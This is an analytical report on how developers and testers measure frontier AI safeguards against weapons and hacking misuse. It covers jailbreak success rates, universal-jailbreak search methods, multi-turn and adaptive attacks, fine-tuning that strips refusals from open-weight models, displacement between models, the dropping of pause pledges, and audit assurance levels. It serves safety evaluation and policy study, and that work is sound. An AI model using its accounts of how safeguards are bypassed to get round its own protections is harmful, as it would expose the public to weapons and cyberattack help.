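Developers have already restricted access and delayed work for this reason, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI with Astra. According to eWeek, OpenAI's training pause in August included its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work. Both companies decided within a few months that their safeguards were good enough to go ahead, so we can't tell from these cases what a company would do if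 it couldn't foresee a solution.

That case may arise with security against theft. In February 2026, Anthropic quoted RAND's judgment that level 5, the highest, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. If only level 5 security could keep the risk from a model's theft below the ceiling, then by this argument no one should train the model until that security existed.

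*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. SaferAI's researchers think every company's policy should contain such a commitment. Anthropic dropped its commitment in February. It said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

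Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It doesn't claim that weak safeguards would be good enough for such a model. In the formula, its argument is partly a claim that s is small, since attackers could get similar help elsewhere. The argument's strength depends on what other companies' models can do and how well those companies protect them.

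Critics object to the reversal itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, and its policy now includes some commitments that apply if it is confident that competitors are doing the same. But Anthropic was already free to pause under the old policy, which also let outsiders know when it would have to.

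## How the strength of a safeguard is measured

Once a developer has worked out the highest failure rate it can accept for its safeguards, such as 1% or 0.05% of serious attempts, it has to find out how often they actually fail. This depends on their robustness, which is how well they hold up against people trying to get past them. Testers measure robustness by the share of attacks that succeed, or by the expert hours or money needed to find a universal jailbreak.

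### Shares, hours and dollars

The share of attacks that succeed is the easiest figure to collect, because a computer can send thousands of prompts and score the answers. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, keeps a public record called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a weapon. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, and for Google's Gemini 4 Neon it is 5.7% and 6.2%. By contrast, FAR.AI, which publishes the *AI Security Leaderboard*, reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time against the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every field tested. A public jailbreak for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged.

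A low share can mean that the attacks were old or weak. A model can also get a perfect score by refusing everything, so some testers measure how often models refuse harmless requests. The index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026) rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. BioTIER, a set of 542 biology prompts from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has separate scores for refusing hazardous prompts and answering benign ones.

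Unlike results from a fixed list of prompts, the time an expert needs to break a safeguard reflects a skilled person's ability to study it and try something new. That time depends on the expert and partly on luck, and a beginner might need much longer. A cost in dollars is easy to compare with an attacker's budget, but it applies only to attackers who have the tester's tools.

All three measures treat successful jailbreaks much alike, although some jailbreaks give access to far more dangerous help than others. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has proposed rating a jailbreak's severity by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. The proposal resembles CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to decide which software flaws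 to fix first. Anthropic published an early draft of its own severity scale when it brought back Fable 5 in July.

### FAR.AI's test of four flagship models

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI for its *AI Security Leaderboard*. The test covers five fields of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and hacking. For each field, the researchers prepared 72 harmful requests, drafted with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Half of the requests ask for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half are less technical but openly harmful.

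The researchers then assembled 1,500 jailbreaks by combining known techniques, most of them from public sources. A program picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. Trying every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI first tried each one on 8 requests per field, then tried the more successful ones on 24 per field. It tried the full set of requests only with jailbreaks that had worked on at least half of the requests in both rounds. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of a field's requests, or 54 of the 72.

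| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attempts | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attempts | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 if one exists |

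The expert's experience made a large difference. Against Grok, 77% of the expert-guided jailbreaks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to either model, so tailored attacks might be even more successful.

FAR.AI calculated the average costs by dividing its spending by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker may need only one, but has to find it and check that it works reliably. FAR.AI therefore made a second estimate, which includes the cost of checking and gives less weight to near-duplicates. For hacking with Grok, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an average of $24, while the second estimate is $206, almost nine times as much. Grok is the cheapest model to break by both measures.

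Biology was the best-defended field. Random search found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four models, and expert guidance found none for Grok 4.5, although it had found ten for the older Grok 4.3. Errors by the automated graders weaken this evidence. When people checked 600 answers, the graders had missed 24% of the successes overall and 33% of those in biology. If the graders missed a third of the successes of every biology jailbreak, one that worked on all 72 requests would score only about 67% and fail the 75% test. The miss rate must vary between jailbreaks, since the study did find universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. The graders missed only 11% of successes in hacking, so the absence of universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 and Sol is more trustworthy there.

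### What the Minimal Standard demands

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards for all frontier models. It requires that no known or easily discovered version of the tested jailbreaks can reliably produce usable help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. Developers can meet it with defences that other companies already use and have described publicly. These include monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, and running independent filters on the whole conversation.

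A model that fails the standard has weaker safeguards than its developer could have built with known methods, but *AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that a model that passes may still be insecure. The tests' most important omission is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly changes an attack in response to the model's behavior. FAR.AI left them out because running them for every jailbreak and request would cost too much. It also says they can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The standard therefore distinguishes weak safeguards from decent ones much better than it distinguishes decent ones from strong ones.

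The tests used ordinary chat, so they don't show how well the safeguards work when a model acts as an agent. FAR.AI also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Cunningham and colleagues found that jailbreaks sometimes made a model's answers much worse, but FAR.AI cites newer research in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

Even the $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is modest. Clymer and colleagues' safety case covers novices with up to $30,000, and some of them could afford the $14,000 if they had FAR.AI's toolkit. They would also have to complete a long search without the developer banning their accounts, which the estimate doesn't account for.

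### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) takes a different approach. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from early 2025, gives developers five steps to follow:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
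3. Collect evidence that they work, with outsiders either gathering it or assessing it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and ideally let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

This process can cover adaptive attacks and any kind of misuse, but it sets no pass mark. Two developers could follow it and still publish results that nobody can compare. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends that developers use shared benchmarks and report how easily people can bypass their safeguards, how well the model performs when they do, and how often it refuses harmless prompts.

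It also calls for separate results for each major way of offering a model, because the safeguards may differ. Even a single setting can greatly change how often attacks succeed. When the technology company Cisco tested Grok 4.1 Fast in long conversations, attacks succeeded 45 percentage points less often with reasoning mode on than with it off.

AISI's tests measure how long its experts need to get past a model's safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported finding universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. It also compared two leading models released six months apart. The experts took 10 minutes to get the older model to answer requests about biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The newer model required a new jailbreak and took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

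The same report found much less progress outside biology, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. More capable models were also not much better at resisting attacks. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much work developers put into their defences, so a company with weak safeguards can improve them without waiting for a better model.

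AISI's 2026 results show how much a fixed set of attacks can miss. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. FAR.AI later tried its 1,500 jailbreaks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal one in any field.

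Something similar happened with GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's system card, as reported by the security company Penligent, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, and FAR.AI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol after the launch found none. The fixes may explain that result, but AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. A developer that relied on FAR.AI's result alone would probably overestimate how much work a skilled attacker needs to do.

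### What a clean result proves

Testers often find no failures at all, which doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a safeguard fails in a share p of attempts, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the chance that another succeeds. The chance of getting through n attempts without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

If p is large, a long run without failures is unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

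p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in n independent trials, one can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To show that a safeguard fails less than 1% of the time, a developer needs about 300 trials without a failure. Showing that it fails less than 0.05% of the time takes about 6,000. A single failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the estimated failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need about 470 trials to show a rate below 1%, or 9,500 to show one below 0.05%.

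Each trial should be a whole attempt to cause harm, because that is what the 1% and 0.05% limits apply to, and an attempt may involve weeks of work and many prompts. The people who beat Anthropic's 2025 public challenge took an average of 50 hours. If each trial took a skilled person that long, 300 trials would take 15,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, and 6,000 would take more than 160 years. No developer can do that much human testing before each release, so a claim of 0.05% has to depend partly on automated attacks, or on a calculation that combines the failure rates of several layers.

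The rule of three also applies only to the kind of attack that the testers tried. FAR.AI's random search, for example, picked 1,000 jailbreaks from more than 100 million possible combinations. None was universal for Fable 5, so we can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of the combinations would pass the study's test. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so hundreds of thousands of combinations could still pass. The result also sets no limit on how many jailbreaks using techniques outside the collection would work.

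### Attackers who adapt

Real attackers' attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each one. Cisco found that attacks continued over several messages succeeded more often than single-message attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 (11.16% versus 2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (24.68% versus 2.74%). Extra tries alone would probably raise the success rate somewhat, but they can't explain why three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better than the single messages. Testers therefore can't use the single-message rate to calculate how a model will do in a long conversation.

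An attacker's skill also affects how often a safeguard breaks. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants sent an average of more than 1,200 each, yet only 26% ever succeeded. Many probably sent just a few messages, and some models were much easier to break than others. Even so, those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that people who find a method keep using it. The average rate overstates how often most participants' messages succeed and understates the success rate of the best participants.

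Repeating similar attacks can also make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a safeguard withstands 6,000 automated attacks, but they are all variations on 60 ideas, and the variations on each idea succeed or fail together. The developer then has only 60 independent trials. It can be confident that the failure rate is below 5%, not below the 0.05% that 6,000 independent trials would support. Even that result applies only to attacks based on ideas like those 60.

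Sharing makes the problem worse because one person's discovery can help everyone else. Suppose, in line with Anthropic's 2025 prediction, that a highly effective public jailbreak is available on one day in ten, and that half of all attacks succeed on those days and none succeed on other days. The average failure rate would be 5%, but a developer that ran all 6,000 trials on one randomly chosen day would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

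Bounty testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5's hacking filters, but the US government restricted the model over a hacking jailbreak on 12 June, three days after its release, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. That jailbreak may not have been universal, so the bounty result could still have been accurate. But the result was a poor guide to whether anyone would soon find a jailbreak serious enough to take the model off the market.

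Adaptive testing can support a more limited claim, for example that ten experts with full access to the product each spent 50 hours and failed. This shows how much skill and effort wasn't enough, but it doesn't give a failure rate for all future attackers. To estimate that rate, the developer also has to judge how many attackers are better than its testers or willing to work longer. Davies stresses in *State of Jailbreaks* that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve, so the developer has to revise that judgment regularly.

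Safeguards can also change over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Between early October and early November 2026, most of the models it followed kept about the same scores, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to about 57%. A developer that loosens a filter in this way may be fixing a real problem for biologists, but it has to retest whether the filter still stops attacks.

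## Why one company's safeguards are not enough

Tests measure how hard it is to get harmful help from a particular model, but attackers can choose which model to ask. Someone Claude refuses to help can try Grok, or download a model and run it at home. Because of this switching, called displacement, a company's safeguards may prevent less harm than their failure rate suggests. FAR.AI found that some leading models were far easier to jailbreak than others, and warns in *AI Security Leaderboard* that terrorists could "shop around" for one that will help them.

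### An example with two models

Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, A and B. As in the earlier invented example, 100 people a year seriously attempt an attack, and each one who gets help from a model adds ten expected deaths. Half of the attackers try A first, and the other half try B first.

| Attackers who get past A | Attackers who get past B | Yearly deaths if blocked attackers give up | Yearly deaths if they try the other model |
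|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no safeguards) | 50% | 750 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 50% | 255 | 505 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 250.5 | 500.5 |
| 1% | 5% | 30 | 59.5 |

A's safeguards are worth having, since they roughly halve the deaths even when every blocked attacker tries B. But once they fail only 1% of the time, making them ten times stronger saves 4.5 lives a year, while doing the same for B's safeguards saves about 445.

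The last column is pessimistic because it assumes that every blocked attacker tries the other model. If only half did, the toll in the second row would be 380. The column also assumes that attackers who fail against A are as likely to succeed against B as anyone else. In practice, they are probably less skilled than average, so B would stop more of them.

A badly protected model matters in this way only if it is capable enough to replace the one that refused. Companies with poor safety practices are spread around the world. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. These grades cover safety practices in general, so they are only a rough guide to which models would help an attacker most, but they suggest that a single country's rules would leave some badly protected models available.

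### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, run and alter, are the hardest to safeguard. A downloaded model, like a stolen one, runs without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the developer can't recall the copies.

Refusal training does come with the download, but it usually hides dangerous knowledge without deleting it, so a downloader can undo it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that several hundred fine-tuning steps, or fewer, consistently defeated the existing protections. (A step is one small adjustment of the parameters.)

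O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. They listed terms common in texts relevant to biological weapons and flagged training documents that contained at least two of them. Their strictest filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the total in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not dangerous in itself.

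The filtered models did much worse on these questions and no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what the earlier methods could withstand. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power used for training.

This was good evidence that missing knowledge is harder to restore than hidden knowledge, but it has limits. The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the 550 billion each model had trained on, so a group with more text and computing power might still restore the knowledge. The models were also small, and the questions tested their knowledge, not whether they could guide someone through laboratory work.

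The filtered models could also use dangerous information if it came from the prompt or a search tool. Another technique, which scrambles the model's internal processing of such material, gave some protection against this. But none of the defences in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents to read. This weakness probably matters more now, because current models are much better at finding and using documents.

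Filtering also works only if the developer chooses to do it, and some developers of open-weight models have done little to prevent misuse. In FAR.AI's tests, low-skill attackers nearly always got help from DeepSeek-V4-Pro without having to alter it.

Mistral argues in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that open weights let businesses add the safety controls that suit their uses, and that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. Open models also let independent researchers study and fix flaws. These benefits are real, but letting businesses add controls does not stop attackers from removing them.

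The harm an open-weight model can do depends on how far it trails the best closed models. O'Brien and colleagues put the gap at six to twelve months, citing research from 2024. In December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind. If the gap for hacking were six to twelve months, an open-weight model as capable as April's Claude Mythos Preview would appear between October 2026 and April 2027. Safeguards on a closed model can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, giving defenders time to fix their software, but those safeguards can't stop the spread once someone releases an equally capable open model.

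### The marginal-risk argument

Displacement gives companies a reason to do less to prevent misuse. If attackers can get equal help elsewhere, a safeguard prevents little harm but still costs money and blocks legitimate work. Anthropic calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis, because it counts only the risk that a company's models add to the risk other models already pose.

The reasoning is sometimes correct. If B in the example had no safeguards and every attacker A blocked then tried B, all 100 would get help, however good A's safeguards were.

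How much a rival's careless release affects a company's capability thresholds depends on what the company compares its models with. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021, and Google DeepMind's, according to METR, is a world without generative AI. With either baseline, the rival's release doesn't make the company's model count as less dangerous. Meta's test is instead how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a natural reading, a dangerous model could stay below Meta's threshold because another model already offers the same help.

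The marginal-risk argument fails when attackers have no equally capable substitute for a model, and for a while the best model has none. GPT-6 Astra broke into a simulated company network that its predecessor had failed to breach on every attempt, so an attacker who couldn't use Astra would have lost an important capability. Suppose the best unguarded alternative adds one expected death per attacker, compared with ten for the leading model. Perfect safeguards on the leading model would then cut expected deaths from 1,000 a year to 100, even if every attacker switched to the alternative.

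The argument can also be true for each company and still lead them all to a bad result. Suppose there are three equally capable models, one with safeguards that fail 1% of the time and two with none. If one of the two companies without safeguards adds equally good ones, all the blocked attackers can move to the last unguarded model, and the death toll stays at 1,000 a year. If both add them, it falls to about 30. Each of the two can truthfully say that acting alone would save nobody, although together they could save about 970 people a year.

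Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can add safeguards to their copies. The marginal-risk argument will therefore continue to apply to any ability that the model provides, but this is no reason for a developer to release a more capable model.

Companies can also use each other as excuses. If one weakens its safeguards because a rival's are poor, the rival has less reason to improve, and a third company can cite both as justification. A restriction can disappear from most of an industry fairly quickly. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, and that all four gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. They may have had independent reasons, but each reversal made it harder for the remaining companies to keep refusing military work.

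Finally, the argument applies mainly to misuse. A rival's poor containment doesn't reduce the value of a company's own sandboxes and monitoring. If they stop the company's agent from breaking into a hospital's computers, they prevent that damage even if the rival's agent attacks a bank.

### Policy clauses about rivals

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. That last condition is easy to meet if the rival has hardly any safeguards, so the main limit is then OpenAI's judgment about overall risk.

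Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has listed what the company plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do in separate columns. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". But it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do.

The July version of the policy adds conditions for using the marginal-risk argument. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its contribution is smaller, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company,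 must both approve the risk report. Outsiders can therefore see when Anthropic relies on its rivals' behaviour, but no rule limits how often it may do so.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had no such exception in its main commitment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The February 2026 rewrite removed this promise.

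Anthropic gave three reasons. Tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to achieve the protections required for future models. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

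The first two reasons explain why Anthropic's example hadn't led to joint action, but don't show that a pause would be a mistake. That depends on whether less careful companies would take the lead and make the world more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" and said it wanted to prepare for it. It therefore gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose. One can defend this as honest, because a company that expects to break a promise should say so early. But it also gave Anthropic's rivals advance notice that the company might not stop.

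Anthropic replaced the general promise with two narrower ones, which depend on its competitors and apply once a model could greatly speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay such a model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If competitors are close but all have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers the case in which several companies are close together and one is careless, which is the most worrying case and also looks the most likely.

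*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company had always been free to revise its policy. Earlier versions of the policy had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This weakens the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise, but the insider concedes that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself.

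Critics think the change will affect other companies too. If Anthropic can't make the commitment, thezvi asks, "why should anyone else?" Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, has a different objection. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots already cause. If she is right, even the old promise to pause would not have addressed important problems.

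The criticism grew in November, when Anthropic was about to go public. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cite the February change as one of their main grounds. The signatories include AI safety researchers as well as people who want AI built as fast as possible, and they numbered more than 1,000 by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

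The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but "quietly" is less fair, because Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons on the same day. The statement is not evidence that Anthropic's filters are worse than other companies'. In FAR.AI's tests, Anthropic's model was one of the two that withstood every attack. A company with some of the best safeguards can still increase the danger by speeding up the race, which is the signatories' main complaint.

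On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause shows that a leading company can still hold back without a binding promise. But Anthropic can end it at any time, and pausing releases doesn't by itself stop a company from training more capable models.

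### Why the question becomes one of industry norms

Anthropic's history suggests that companies influence each other. Within months of Anthropic introducing its first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Anthropic says the ideas behind these policies helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Other companies had reasons to copy a written policy, which is fairly easy to adopt. A long pause is much harder because a company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff to rivals that don't.

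An industry norm, a practice that companies follow because others expect it, could reduce that cost. If customers, investors and insurers expected every frontier developer to have the same minimum safeguards, a careful company would lose less business to a careless one. Attackers blocked by one company would also have fewer alternatives. Developers of open-weight models would have to adopt the norm before releasing a dangerous model, since nobody can enforce it on the copies afterwards.

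Companies are more likely to follow a norm if they can tell whether their rivals follow it too. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether its promises about competitors apply. A rival's own assurances aren't enough, because a company with weak safeguards has an incentive to describe them as strong. Anthropic thinks that third parties should eventually decide whether each frontier developer's safety arguments are good enough, and that auditors and standards organisations could begin this work on a voluntary basis.

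## What independent assurance can establish

Assurance is work that gives other people justified confidence in a claim about a system or a company. Suppose a developer says its safeguards keep novices from getting enough help from its model to make a biological weapon. Its customers, rivals and regulators can't see the records of filter failures or the list of exempt users, so they have to trust either the developer or someone who has examined this evidence.

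### One claim, checked in different ways

A tester attacks the safeguards and records the result, for example that ten experts spent 50 hours each and found no universal jailbreak. An evaluator also interprets that result, for example by asking whether the experts were more skilled than the attackers the developer is worried about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any work that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation behind it, so a test is a simple evaluation. It uses "verification" for confirming that a specific statement is true, such as the developer's statement that it runs the filters on all its products.

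An auditor may do all of this, but also systematically compares the company's records and practices with stated claims or standards. For the biology claim, the auditor might check that the filters the experts attacked are the ones customers use, ask for test results the developer didn't publish, and find out who approved the release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments more narrowly, as evaluations of models that confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. Even an excellent assessment of that kind could fail to reveal that a manager had overruled the biology team.

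An outside body may certify the company, which means formally stating that it meets a published standard. In accreditation, another body confirms that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. An accredited auditor's report deserves more trust, but accreditation provides no evidence about the biology filters.

Companies can also employ internal auditors, who examine other departments' work and report to the board. They can check throughout the year whether engineers retest the biology filters after each change, and they can see material that the company wouldn't show an outsider. Boards and regulators can use their findings, and an outside auditor can build on them. But internal auditors work for the company whose claim is in question, so their word alone shouldn't satisfy a rival.

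### Why audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of companies whose AI systems are at most a year behind the best, focusing on models whose parameters are not public. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by the systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that already assess frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the proposal but also know from experience what evaluators lack.

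The main reason to audit a whole company is that an accurate finding about one part of it can mislead people about the overall danger, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. Suppose auditors correctly find that the biology filters on a developer's main chatbot are excellent. The developer may still have given one customer a version with weaker filters, or it may loosen the main filters a week later. An attacker may split a project into several conversations that each look harmless, or a thief may copy the model from a badly guarded server.

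### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The levels don't rate safety, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they would still have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Can query several versions of one system, switch its filters on and off, and read some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring failures of safeguards | The company's written statements are true |
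| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to the inner workings of key systems, plus samples of logs, safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | Sloppy work, selective reporting of good results, and gaps between policy and practice | The samples are representative, and nobody is deliberately deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
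| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Checks on the hardware itself, surprise inspections, and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Nobody is using an evasion technique that the designers have never heard of |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as a treaty between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

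Extra time alone doesn't justify much more confidence in the biology claim. Suppose five testers work full time for three weeks, and each serious attempt to get past the safeguards takes 50 hours, as in Anthropic's public challenge. They can make 12 attempts. If the attempts are independent and all 12 fail, the auditors can be 95% confident only that such attempts succeed less than about 22% of the time. Six months of the same work without a success would lower that limit to about 3%, still far above the 0.05% required for the stronger model in the earlier invented example. The higher levels help more by giving auditors access to the developer's records, which may show how often attackers got through in ordinary use and how long the developer took to notice.

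### The parts of independence

Readers also need to know how much influence the company had over the findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. But a company can influence an evaluation without paying the evaluator, by choosing a friendly one, restricting what the evaluator examines, controlling what it publishes, or picking one that helped design what it is now checking.

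An evaluator may be independent in some of these respects and not in others. If a charity pays for a test of the biology filters, but the developer allows the testers to use only short conversations in English, the result may still make the filters look better than they are. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop around for an auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

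### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic calls the access "employee-like". Evaluators who work inside a company like this are called embedded evaluators.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for such arrangements. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Such testing could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers all internal use, and nobody can learn about these procedures by questioning the model.

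METR's funding is a point in its favour, because it relies mainly on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does, however, use large amounts of free model access from the companies it studies. Anthropic also chose METR, and METR had earlier prototyped the idea of tying safeguards to measured capabilities, which many developers then built into their policies. METR may therefore understand these policies better than most auditors would, but it may also be slower to conclude that the basic idea is wrong.

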